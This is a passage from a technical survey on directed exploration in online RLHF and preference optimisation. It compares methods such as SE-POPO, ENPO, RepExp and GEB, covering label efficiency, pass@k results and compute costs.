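Zhang, Tang and colleagues avoided the problem of using a reward model as judge in a programming experiment, where both the preference labels and the final scores came from running the code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on pairs of programs, labelling the one that passed more tests as preferred. With DEPO, the model solved 62.5 per cent of easy problems and 18.8 per cent of medium ones, about four points more than with XPO on both. On hard problems, where good programs are presumably rarest and exploration should help most, it solved 9.7 per cent with DEPO, 9.4 with XPO and 8.7 with plain DPO.

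## What should a new response be compared with?

An exploration bonus can get a new response rated, but how informative the label is also depends on the other response in the pair. Suppose two promising answers are worth 6 and 7 points and a mediocre one is worth 0. If raters compare each promising answer with the mediocre one, they choose the 6-point answer 99.75 per cent of the time and the 7-point answer 99.91 per cent. It takes about 11,000 labels for the difference between those rates to be twice its standard error. If raters compare the promising answers with each other, they choose the better one 73 per cent of the time, and about 15 labels give the same confidence.

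### Why lopsided comparisons teach so little

Fisher information measures how much information a label provides about the difference in reward, Δ. In the Bradley-Terry model it is σ(Δ) × (1 − σ(Δ)), which is also the slope of σ at Δ. Estimating Δ with a standard error of s takes about 1/(s² × Fisher information) labels.

| Difference in reward | Raters choose the better response | Information in one label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
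|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |

For large differences the slope is close to exp(−Δ), so the number of labels grows like exp(Δ).

Proofs about online RLHF usually start by limiting the learner's error in predicting raters' choices, which the labels measure directly. They then convert this into an error in reward:

error in reward ≈ error in predicted probability / slope of σ at the true difference.

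If rewards span R points, the slope can be as small as about exp(−R), so the conversion can multiply the error by about exp(R). This causes the exponential factor in earlier guarantees, including XPO's exp(2R), which Xie and colleagues considered intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. A large R is realistic for questions with one correct answer, where raters almost always reject the alternatives.

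Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that an algorithm can avoid the exponential factor by comparing a new response with one that is nearly as good. The slope then stays close to its maximum of 1/4, however wide the full range of rewards.

### A partner that improves in stages

Their method, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the partner. It uses the bonus of POPO, one of the methods in the DEPO experiments, and minimises

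label loss − α × average probability that the policy's response beats the partner's.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bonus is nearly the same for a response 6 points better than the partner's as for one 7 points better. Labels from comparing each response with the partner's could hardly show which of the two is better either.

As in DEPO, the practical version keeps only the part of the bonus that depends on the partner's response y′, which here is the average of σ(−β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))). Chen and colleagues prove that this approximation makes little difference when β is small.

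Training runs in stages. The first partner is the reference model, and the policy that each stage produces becomes the partner for the next. Suppose the best response is worth 6 points and the first partner's response is worth 0. Suppose also that each stage ends with a response whose win rate against the partner is 10 percentage points below the best response's. The best response beats the first partner's 99.8 per cent of the time, so the first stage ends with a response that wins 89.8 per cent of the time, which makes it worth about 2.2 points. The second stage reaches about 4.2 points, and the third about 5.3.

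To reach 5.3 against the original partner, the learner would have to reduce its error in win rate from 10 percentage points to 0.24. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so that would take about 1,800 times as many labels as one stage, while three stages take three times as many.

In the general theorem, the number of stages is R rounded up, and the number of labels grows with R⁷. For a range of R = 5 points, R⁷ is about 78,000, while the corresponding factor for XPO, exp(4R), is about 5 × 10⁸. The other constants differ, so the ratio of these figures is not an estimate of how many fewer labels a real training run would need.

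The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds in a stage, and a limit on the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model. This limit is fairly mild, because a best response with a probability of 0.0000037 in the reference model corresponds to a divergence of only 12.5. The main proof also makes a stronger assumption, that the probability of each choice is a weighted sum of known features, but an appendix extends the result to more general models.

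Chen and colleagues took a Llama-3-8B model that had been fine-tuned on example responses and trained it for three iterations, using a reward model to rate its responses. The same reward model judged the responses for the first two columns below, and GPT-4-class models judged them for the others. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Method | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench |
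|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first in every column, but it led XPO by at most 0.6 points when the training reward model was the judge. The table gives no measure of variation between runs. On nine academic tests, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained with the two bonus methods produced responses about 4 per cent longer than those trained with DPO. Chen and colleagues expected this because a bonus that lowers the probability of existing responses favours longer ones.

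In Zhang, Tang and colleagues' later DEPO experiments, the AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, XPO and POPO (the routine that SE-POPO runs in each stage) match those in the earlier table to the first decimal place, and the other win rates differ by at most 0.2 points. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so the two tables probably should not count as independent confirmation that XPO's bonus helps.

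### The current policy, the reference model or an earlier policy

Xie and colleagues warn that using the current policy for both responses, which seems the obvious way to get close comparisons, can stop a learner from exploring when β is small. This can happen even if the reference model often gives good responses.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of one half each, β is 0.02, and the learner knows only that one of them is half a point better. B is better, but raters choose A 38 per cent of the time. If the first label favours A, the learner concludes that A is better, and its new policy gives B a probability of about one in 72 billion. If both responses then come from the new policy, practically every later pair consists of two copies of A, and the learner learns nothing from it. If the reference model supplies the second response instead, B appears in about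 half of the later pairs, and raters soon correct the mistake.

The reference model is therefore a useful safeguard, but comparisons with it become more lopsided as the policy improves. Using an earlier policy as the partner is a compromise. SE-POPO replaces its partner after each stage, and Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's guarantee also holds when the partner is drawn at random from all the policies so far.

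Chen and colleagues tested the first two choices with iterative DPO. After two iterations, the policy beat the starting model about 87 per cent of the time with either choice. After three, it won 91.2 per cent of the time when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4 per cent when one came from the reference model. The average rewards for the third iteration seem to be swapped in their table. Judging by their main results, the average reward was −0.02 with both responses from the current policy and −2.63 with one from the reference model. These results fit the idea that comparing with a fixed model becomes less informative as the policy improves.

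Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compared more options on two sets of prompts, with three runs of each. A reward model provided the labels and judged the win rates against the starting model:

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF, iteration 2 | Safe-RLHF, iteration 3 | Iterative-Prompt, iteration 2 | Iterative-Prompt, iteration 3 |
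|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Current policy and reference model | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

On Iterative-Prompt, pairing each new response with one from the reference model gave the best result after two iterations, but pairing it with one from the current policy did better after three, much as in Chen and colleagues' test. On Safe-RLHF, the choice between the two made little difference. By the end, drawing both responses from the reference model gave clearly the worst results on both sets.

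The mixed sampler comes from an analysis of how quickly gradient descent fits the rewards. Part of the time it chooses both responses evenly. Otherwise, it draws one response that leans toward those the policy has made more likely and one that leans the other way. Together, these give each pair a weight proportional to

2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ),

where Δ is the difference in the policy's internal rewards. This is exactly one divided by the slope of σ, so the extra weight on lopsided pairs cancels the weakness of their training signal. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in any reward difference after T steps is at most 0.611 to the power 2ᵀ − 1, compared with 0.588ᵀ for even sampling. After five steps, these limits are about 0.0000002 and 0.07.

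The theorem assumes exact gradients, which would take unlimited labels, and a separately adjustable score for each response. A pair one point apart in reward needs only 27 per cent more weight than an even pair, but a pair six points apart would need 101 times as much. The sampler therefore does not prevent the number of labels needed from growing exponentially as comparisons become more lopsided. SE-POPO avoids this growth by replacing the partner.

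For language models, Shi and colleagues draw some pairs of responses from the current policy π alone. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) × π₀^(−1/2), which is further than π from the reference model π₀. The other comes from a distribution proportional to π^(1/2) × π₀^(1/2), which is halfway between π and π₀. They approximate both distributions by combining the two models' scores for each next token. After three iterations, the mixed sampler had the highest average win rate on both sets, but its 0.9-point lead on Iterative-Prompt is within the variation between runs.

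### When no single score describes the preferences

A group of raters can have inconsistent preferences even when each rater's own preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to an equal number of labels on each pair would give all three responses the same reward and predict an even split on every pair.

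A general preference model drops the scores and assigns a probability to each pair directly. There may then be no best response, so researchers treat training as a game between two policies. The first tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

P(π₁ beats π₂) − β KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + β KL(π₂ ‖ π₀).

The target is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time after accounting for the penalties. In the example, if the reference model gives the three responses equally often, the equilibrium does too. A policy that always gave A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always gave C.

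Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), a standard method for this game, repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy and shifts probability toward responses that beat that policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that INPO can fail in the same way as online DPO.

In their example, A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C are evenly matched. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The reference model gives A and C a probability of exp(−1/(4β)) each and B the rest. Until A or C appears, every pair compares B with itself, so the labels provide no information and the learner stays at the reference model, as in the proof about online DPO. With β = 0.02, A and C each have a probability of 0.0000037, and there is at least an even chance that the first 33,000 pairs contain neither.

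### Searching for opponents

In this game, a policy's quality depends on the opponent that does best against it. Even if the training data contains good responses, it may contain none like that opponent's. Nan and colleagues' method, ENPO, therefore trains a second policy, the explorer, to supply responses for comparison.

Each round, ENPO collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. Raters compare these responses with new ones from the current policy to estimate how often each would win. ENPO then updates the policy toward the likely winners, with an added term that raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses. This term has the opposite sign to XPO's bonus and is meant to keep the update stable.

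The exploration comes from the choice of explorer. ENPO searches for the explorer and the alternative policy that maximise

The numerator of the ratio is the square of how differently the new and alternative policies treat the explorer's responses, relative to the policy's own. The denominator is λ plus how differently they treat the pairs collected so far.

"Differently" refers to differences in log-probability. The denominator averages the squares of these differences over the pairs in each past round, then sums the averages. A large ratio means the alternative policy is similar to the new one on the existing data but differs from it on the explorer's responses, so labels on those responses could show which policy is right. Das and colleagues' uncertainty formula for choosing pairs has the same logic.

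Nan and colleagues prove that the best policy's average regret shrinks roughly like 1/√T, without a factor of exp(1/β). However, the batch sizes in the theorem require t² × (t + 1) labels in round t, or about 26 million over 100 rounds. Halving the bound on regret takes about four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues did not try to minimise the batch sizes. Their second algorithm, BENPO, has total regret that grows only with log T, but it has to solve the estimated game exactly in every round.

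### What the practical version achieved

Searching over all policies is infeasible for a language model, so the practical version, DENPO, trains the explorer with a DPO-style loss. It treats whichever response gained more log-probability in the latest policy update as the preferred one. The ideal solution is an explorer proportional to

πₜ₋₁(y) × (πₜ(y)/πₜ₋₁(y))^(1/b),

where b is the strength of a KL penalty. For b below 1, the explorer moves further in the direction of the latest update. With b = 2/3, it has the same form as the distribution in Shi and colleagues' sampler that goes beyond the current policy, with the previous policy in place of the reference model. This simplification drops the denominator of ENPO's ratio, so the explorer no longer checks which responses past comparisons have covered.

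Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts, with three runs of each method. They tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO. The table gives win rates for the smallest (the default) and the largest, with standard deviations between runs:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 45.3 ± 2.6 |
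| INPO, default step | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| INPO, eight times the step | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
| DENPO, eight times the step | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

At the default step size, DENPO was no better than INPO. Larger steps improved DENPO but made INPO worse than the untrained model. The largest step was paired with a β one quarter of the default, a setting in which exploration should matter more. But a learner that only failed to find rare responses would stay near its starting point, as in the three-response proof. INPO's collapse looks more like instability, which DENPO's stabilising term addresses directly. Nan and colleagues report no run with only the stabilising term or only the explorer, so DENPO's gain may have little to do with exploration.

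DENPO takes about twice as many GPU-hours per iteration as INPO. To match compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six iterations, which took 45.9 GPU-hours, against 47.9 for three iterations of DENPO. On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, DENPO scored 57.9 per cent and INPO 45.6, but INPO had got worse during the extra training. Against the best scores from any of INPO's six iterations, DENPO led by 3.8 points on that measure, 1.2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 2.2 on Arena-Hard, and the two tied on MT-Bench. DENPO also scored higher than XPO in fewer GPU-hours, reaching 57.4 per cent after 31.3 hours, against XPO's 45.7 after 37.7. These comparisons use a single run of each method.

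During training, the preferences came from a reward model that gives each response a single score. Such scores cannot produce cyclic preferences, so the experiment did not test DENPO on the kind that motivates the game.

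## Can directed exploration find answers the starting model rarely gives?

Good answers are easier to count in mathematics than in chat, where raters draw no sharp line between good and mediocre responses. A program can compare each final answer to a math problem with the correct one, so researchers can find problems that the starting model, called the base model in this literature, almost never solves. They can then test whether exploration helps on those problems.

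These experiments replace human preferences with a checker, which costs almost nothing to run, is always consistent and needs no reward model that might score unfamiliar responses incorrectly. This isolates the search for a correct answer, so the results show whether a method can change what a model writes, but not whether it makes better use of raters' labels. In one respect the search is harder than in RLHF. When two responses are both poor, a checker marks both wrong, whereas a rater still picks the better one, which lets the policy improve in small steps.

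The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each problem and gives correct ones a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is correct, its reward is 0.875 above the average, and the others are 0.125 below. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero, so the problem has no effect on the reward-driven part of the update, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Online DPO likewise learns nothing from a pair of identical responses.

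### Counting solved problems with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it for one problem, researchers usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k of the n, picked at random, include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. If two of ten samples are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

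A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its pass@1 across the two problems has risen from 16 to 45 per cent, but the base model has the higher pass@k when k is 7 or more. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

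At large k, lucky guesses start to affect the results. Many of these experiments use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time.

### Does ordinary reinforcement learning add new answers?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models behave much as in the example with problems A and B. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 per cent ahead at k = 128.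 On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct responses to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5 per cent of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct response used valid reasoning. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork.

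"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that reinforcement learning raises the probability of solutions the base model already writes, but loses some of the rare ones. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and started a debate over whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

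Some of their tests involved simple remedies for poor exploration. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's did not close the gap either. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, which is surprising if the penalty preserves variety, as Rafailov and colleagues suggested.

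Most later tests of released models agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) studied 20 models trained from "thinking" models, which already write long chains of reasoning. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five held up when Yang resampled the models or read the solutions. Under tight length limits, much of the gain came from finishing before the limit. In a smaller test, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, a difference of one problem in thirty.

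The gain in accuracy can come without the loss of variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and replaced its next token only where its top choice differed from the trained model's. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in accuracy. In 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent of the gain, which fits Kim and No's finding that the opening of a solution matters a great deal.

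The best evidence that training can extend ability comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, in which Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol within 256 tokens. The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts that combined several steps. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Sixty per cent of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts, so the model could earn rewards while it was still discovering them. They found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying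 logic circuits.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also point to ProRL, a 2025 project whose researchers reported that much longer training made some previously unreachable problems solvable. Yang's comparison includes a later ProRL model. At that model's own length limit, its whole gain on physics came from finishing answers within the limit. This does not refute the original claim about longer training, because physics was outside the main focus of the model's training.

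Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on standard mathematics problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. It can go further when easier problems reward the model for learning parts of a harder solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether the base model can carry out each step and whether it ever writes a complete solution. Some of the three small models it tested could perform every step reliably but failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start improving them.

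Cai and colleagues obtained a similar benefit on mathematics. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This method is an alternative to exploration because the teacher supplied outside information.

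### Measuring novelty from hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, look for new solutions without a teacher. Their method, RepExp, measures how much a response differs from others to the same problem, using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads each token. Like DEPO, it averages the last layer over the whole response and compresses the result, but it then also subtracts the average over all the responses being compared. If h is the resulting list for a new response, its novelty is the elliptical bonus

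hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the responses chosen so far.

This is the square of the uncertainty measure that Das and colleagues used, with single responses in place of differences between two.

Suppose h has only two numbers, λ is 1, and the three responses chosen so far all have h = (2, 0). Σ is then diagonal, with entries 13 and 1. Another response with h = (2, 0) has a novelty of 4/13, or 0.31, while one with h = (0, 2) has a novelty of 4. A response with h = (2, 1) mostly resembles the earlier ones, but its small component in the new direction raises its novelty to 1.31. The name refers to the ellipse formed by points of equal novelty, which here is 3.6 times as long in the familiar direction as in the new one.

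An older approach counts how often each kind of response has appeared. If each kind had its own position in the list, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere, the elliptical bonus would be 1/(λ + n), where n is that count. With λ = 1, an unseen kind gets a bonus of 1 and a kind seen nine times gets 0.1. Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so methods for language models use a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often similar responses have appeared.

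In 2025, Bai and colleagues brought pseudo-counts to preference training with COPO. Tuyls and colleagues place COPO among several methods that show early promise in learning from fewer samples but need additional networks. They knew of no test of whether such methods take a model beyond its base model's abilities on reasoning problems, so COPO doesn't yet help answer this section's question.

### From choosing samples to training

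Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus on a fixed model. For each problem they drew thousands of responses, usually 6,400, checked a random one and then repeatedly checked the one with the highest bonus. They counted how many checks it took to find a correct answer. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp was over 50 per cent more efficient than random picking on four of the mathematics and programming tasks. The gains were generally largest for stronger models and harder problems. Some of the weakest models did worse than with random picking, presumably because their hidden states contain less information about what a response means.

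RepExp also failed to help when the samples were drawn at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent text looks novel without being more likely to contain an answer.

Like any selection rule, RepExp reduces how many samples must be checked here, but not how many must be generated. This helps when checking is expensive. When selecting from generated protein sequences, RepExp needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible one, compared with 240 for random selection. However, a structure-prediction model did the checking instead of a laboratory.

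Tuyls and colleagues also tried using the bonus during generation to steer each new response away from earlier ones. On 200 hard problems, this method solved fewer than ordinary sampling until about 500 to 600 attempts per problem, after which it solved more. They describe the result as preliminary.

For training, they added the bonus to the reward in GRPO. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and each response receives

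1 if correct, otherwise 0, plus 0.01 × its novelty among the eight.

Σ includes the response itself, which keeps the novelty between 0 and 1. The bonus therefore never adds more than 0.01, far too little to bring a wrong answer's reward close to a correct one's. The bonus matters most when all eight responses are correct. Plain GRPO then gives no training signal, but with the bonus the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation turns these differences into a full-strength signal in favour of the less usual solutions.

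RepExp adds no bonus when all eight responses are wrong, because Tuyls and colleagues found that adding one hurt performance. So it can stop a policy from settling on one way of solving a problem, but it does not reward exploration on problems where the policy fails completely. It also compares each response only with others in the same group, and keeps no record of what the model tried earlier in training.

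Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each method and tested it on school mathematics, competition mathematics and AIME 2024. Plain GRPO solved more problems than the base model when given few attempts per problem but fewer when given many, as Yue and colleagues had found. With RepExp, the trained model matched or improved on the base model's pass rate with many attempts and lost little with few. On AIME, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. The reduction in attempts was larger on the other two test sets, up to 13-fold.

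The AIME 2024 comparison is the least certain, because the test has only 30 problems and Tuyls and colleagues also used them to choose which version of each model to keep. They also found that the base model gave lower probabilities to RepExp's responses than to GRPO's but, as with GEB, lower probabilities alone are not evidence of new ideas.

### GEB on problems the model failed twice

Li, Oh and Li tested their exploration bonus, GEB, on problems chosen to need exploration. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, they started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the 5,000 or so that Qwen2.5-7B solved in at least one of two attempts. On the remaining 12,000 they trained the model with DPO, with and without the bonus, on pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The table gives pass@16 on three separate benchmarks:

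| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 | 56.94 |
| GEB with 2 − π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 | 61.87 |
| GEB with 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 | 62.75 |
| GEB with arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 | 62.26 |

The average gain of 5 to 6 points is much larger than GEB's gains on ordinary chat prompts, and all three versions improved on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with a bonus helping most where good responses are uncommon. The AIME gain is fewer than two of 30 problems, but the MATH-500 gain is 15 or 16 of 500. Li, Oh and Li do not report how much the results of this test varied between runs.

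Failing twice is a weak sign that an answer is rare, though. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of ten has an 81 per cent chance of staying in the training set, and the model has about the same chance of solving it within sixteen attempts. Each training pair also needs a correct response, so a problem with no correct sampled response could not contribute. The test therefore covers uncommon answers, but provides little evidence about answers that the model almost never gives.

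Li, Oh and Li do not report the untrained model's pass@16 either, so the table fits two explanations. Plain DPO may have narrowed the model's range of answers, and GEB may only have prevented some of that loss, as RepExp does. Or GEB may have raised pass@16 above the untrained model's.

### Absent or only rare?

A language model gives practically every text a probability above zero, so hardly any answer is strictly absent. Sampling can't establish absence either, as Qu notes, because it can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a model fails n times in a row, its success rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, or 0.3 per cent for 1,024 failures. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' puzzle, the base model never succeeded in over 32,000 attempts across 32 problems, but its average success rate could still have been as high as 1 in 11,000.

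In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a simple game to measure how common an answer must be for training to find it. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but if it fails twice, the player should switch to another tool. They trained small models from scratch on millions of games so they could control how often the models had seen the switch, and then applied GRPO.

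When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch a quarter to a half less frequent, because the key kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that appeared once in 232 decisions. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups with at least one success from switching. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80.

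A method of solving mathematics problems that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would produce a success in about one of every 125 groups of eight samples. If the figure of 35 also applied here, training would need roughly 4,400 groups, or 35,000 samples, for an even chance of learning the method, which is a modest training run. A method that succeeds once in a million attempts would need 35 million samples. These numbers are only a guide to scale, because the threshold varied with the learning rate and model size even within the game. They suggest that directed exploration could cut both sample counts by a factor of about ten if it made the rare solution method ten times as likely to appear early on.

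Neither RepExp nor GEB has shown such an increase on problems with no correct samples, since both learn from a problem only after the model has solved it at least once. They could still help indirectly if an approach learned on one problem works on another. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw this kind of transfer in one run of their game. On one of the nine obstacles, the model never tried the alternative tool during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned from the other obstacles to change tools after repeated failures.

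## What does directed exploration cost?

Directed exploration uses other resources to save labels. A system may generate more responses for each label, do more computation at each update, and need several trial runs to tune its extra settings. The table compares three kinds of method on these requirements, using one experiment for each kind.

| Cost | Ensemble selection (Asghari and colleagues) | Bonus in the loss (GEB) | Hidden-state novelty (Tuyls and colleagues) |
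|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A tenth as many as offline RLHF, partly thanks to online updating | As many as plain DPO, for a slightly higher win rate | Fewer checks to find a correct answer in a fixed pool |
| Responses per prompt | 16, as in the undirected online variant | 2, as in plain DPO | 8 in training, as in plain GRPO; 6,400 or more when selecting from a pool |
| Computation | 100 small heads on a shared network | One more term in the loss | 1.37 times as long per training step, often avoidable |
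| Tuning | Design of the heads | Weight of the bonus | Weight of the bonus and number of features |

### Where the extra work goes

In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, directed selection needed no more responses than undirected online training, because both generated sixteen per prompt. Compared with offline RLHF, the directed variant generated more responses per label but fewer overall. It generated 32 per label, sixteen for the labelled prompt and sixteen for a second, unlabelled prompt. Offline RLHF generated four per label, two for the rater and two more when it trained the policy. The directed variant used 20,000 labels, for a total of 640,000 responses, while offline RLHF used 200,000 labels, for a total of 800,000.

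The ensemble also required little extra computation, since its 100 heads added well under 5 per cent to the model's size. Asghari and colleagues froze the shared network while training the heads, so each head's update changed only a small network. Choosing a pair takes 1,600 scores and 120 variances per prompt, which is far less computation than generating sixteen responses. The directed variant also used a larger network for its point estimate, but this probably does not explain its lead, because Asghari and colleagues found that the same change did not improve the other variants.

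Selection can be slow when the rule requires more computation. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, selection made each round take about twenty times as long.

The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), which is added to the loss, reuses responses that the system has already drawn, so it needs no extra samples and almost no extra computation. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* describes uncertainty estimation as generally too computationally demanding for large language models, but Asghari and colleagues' figures suggest that this is not true of methods whose heads share one network.

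GEB's main drawback is that the weight on its bonus needs tuning. Li, Oh and Li tried weights of 1, 0.01, 0.0001 and so on down to 10⁻⁸, and reported the best result. On mathematics problems, they used weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005 for GEB's three versions, a ten-million-fold range. The versions produce bonuses of very different sizes, so a weight that suits one is little help in choosing weights for the others.

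Searching for the best bonus weight with human raters would use up labels as well as computing time. After the first iteration, the model in each run generates its own responses, so five runs need nearly five sets of labels. If a bonus halved the labels needed per run, trying five weights would still take about 2.5 times as many labels as one run without a bonus. Developers can avoid this by tuning the weight with a simulated rater, if the best weight is the same for human raters.

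The label counts also leave out the comparisons used for evaluation. Asghari and colleagues saved about 20 versions of the offline policy during training and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. This took about 20,000 comparisons, as many as the directed variant used for training. The simulator made these comparisons, but without it human raters would have had to make them.

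RepExp, the hidden-state method, took 1.37 times as long per training step as plain GRPO because it ran each response through the starting model to get hidden states. Tuyls and colleagues point out that this extra pass is unnecessary if training includes a KL penalty, which already requires running the starting model. Most RLHF includes one. Using the current policy's hidden states instead would also avoid the extra pass.

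Selecting from a large pool reduces the number of responses that need checking, but it doesn't save computation because the model has to generate the whole pool first. Tuyls and colleagues' version that steers each token needs at least one extra pass through the model per token, even when the choice is limited to 128 candidates.

### A break-even price

Whether extra responses are worth generating depends on the price of a label. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference label costs about $1.30, based on payments of at least $60,000 to crowdworkers for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. For an eight-billion-parameter language model, they use a commercial rate of $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.08 per million tokens written.

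Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and a response 300, and the reward model costs as much to run as the language model. The language model reads the prompt and writes the response, and the reward model reads both. One extra candidate then costs

700 × $0.05/1,000,000 + 300 × $0.08/1,000,000 = $0.000059.

Drawing sixteen candidates instead of two adds the cost of generating 14 more, or about $0.0008 per label. If a label's price is p and this extra cost is e, selection breaks even when it reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction e/(p + e).

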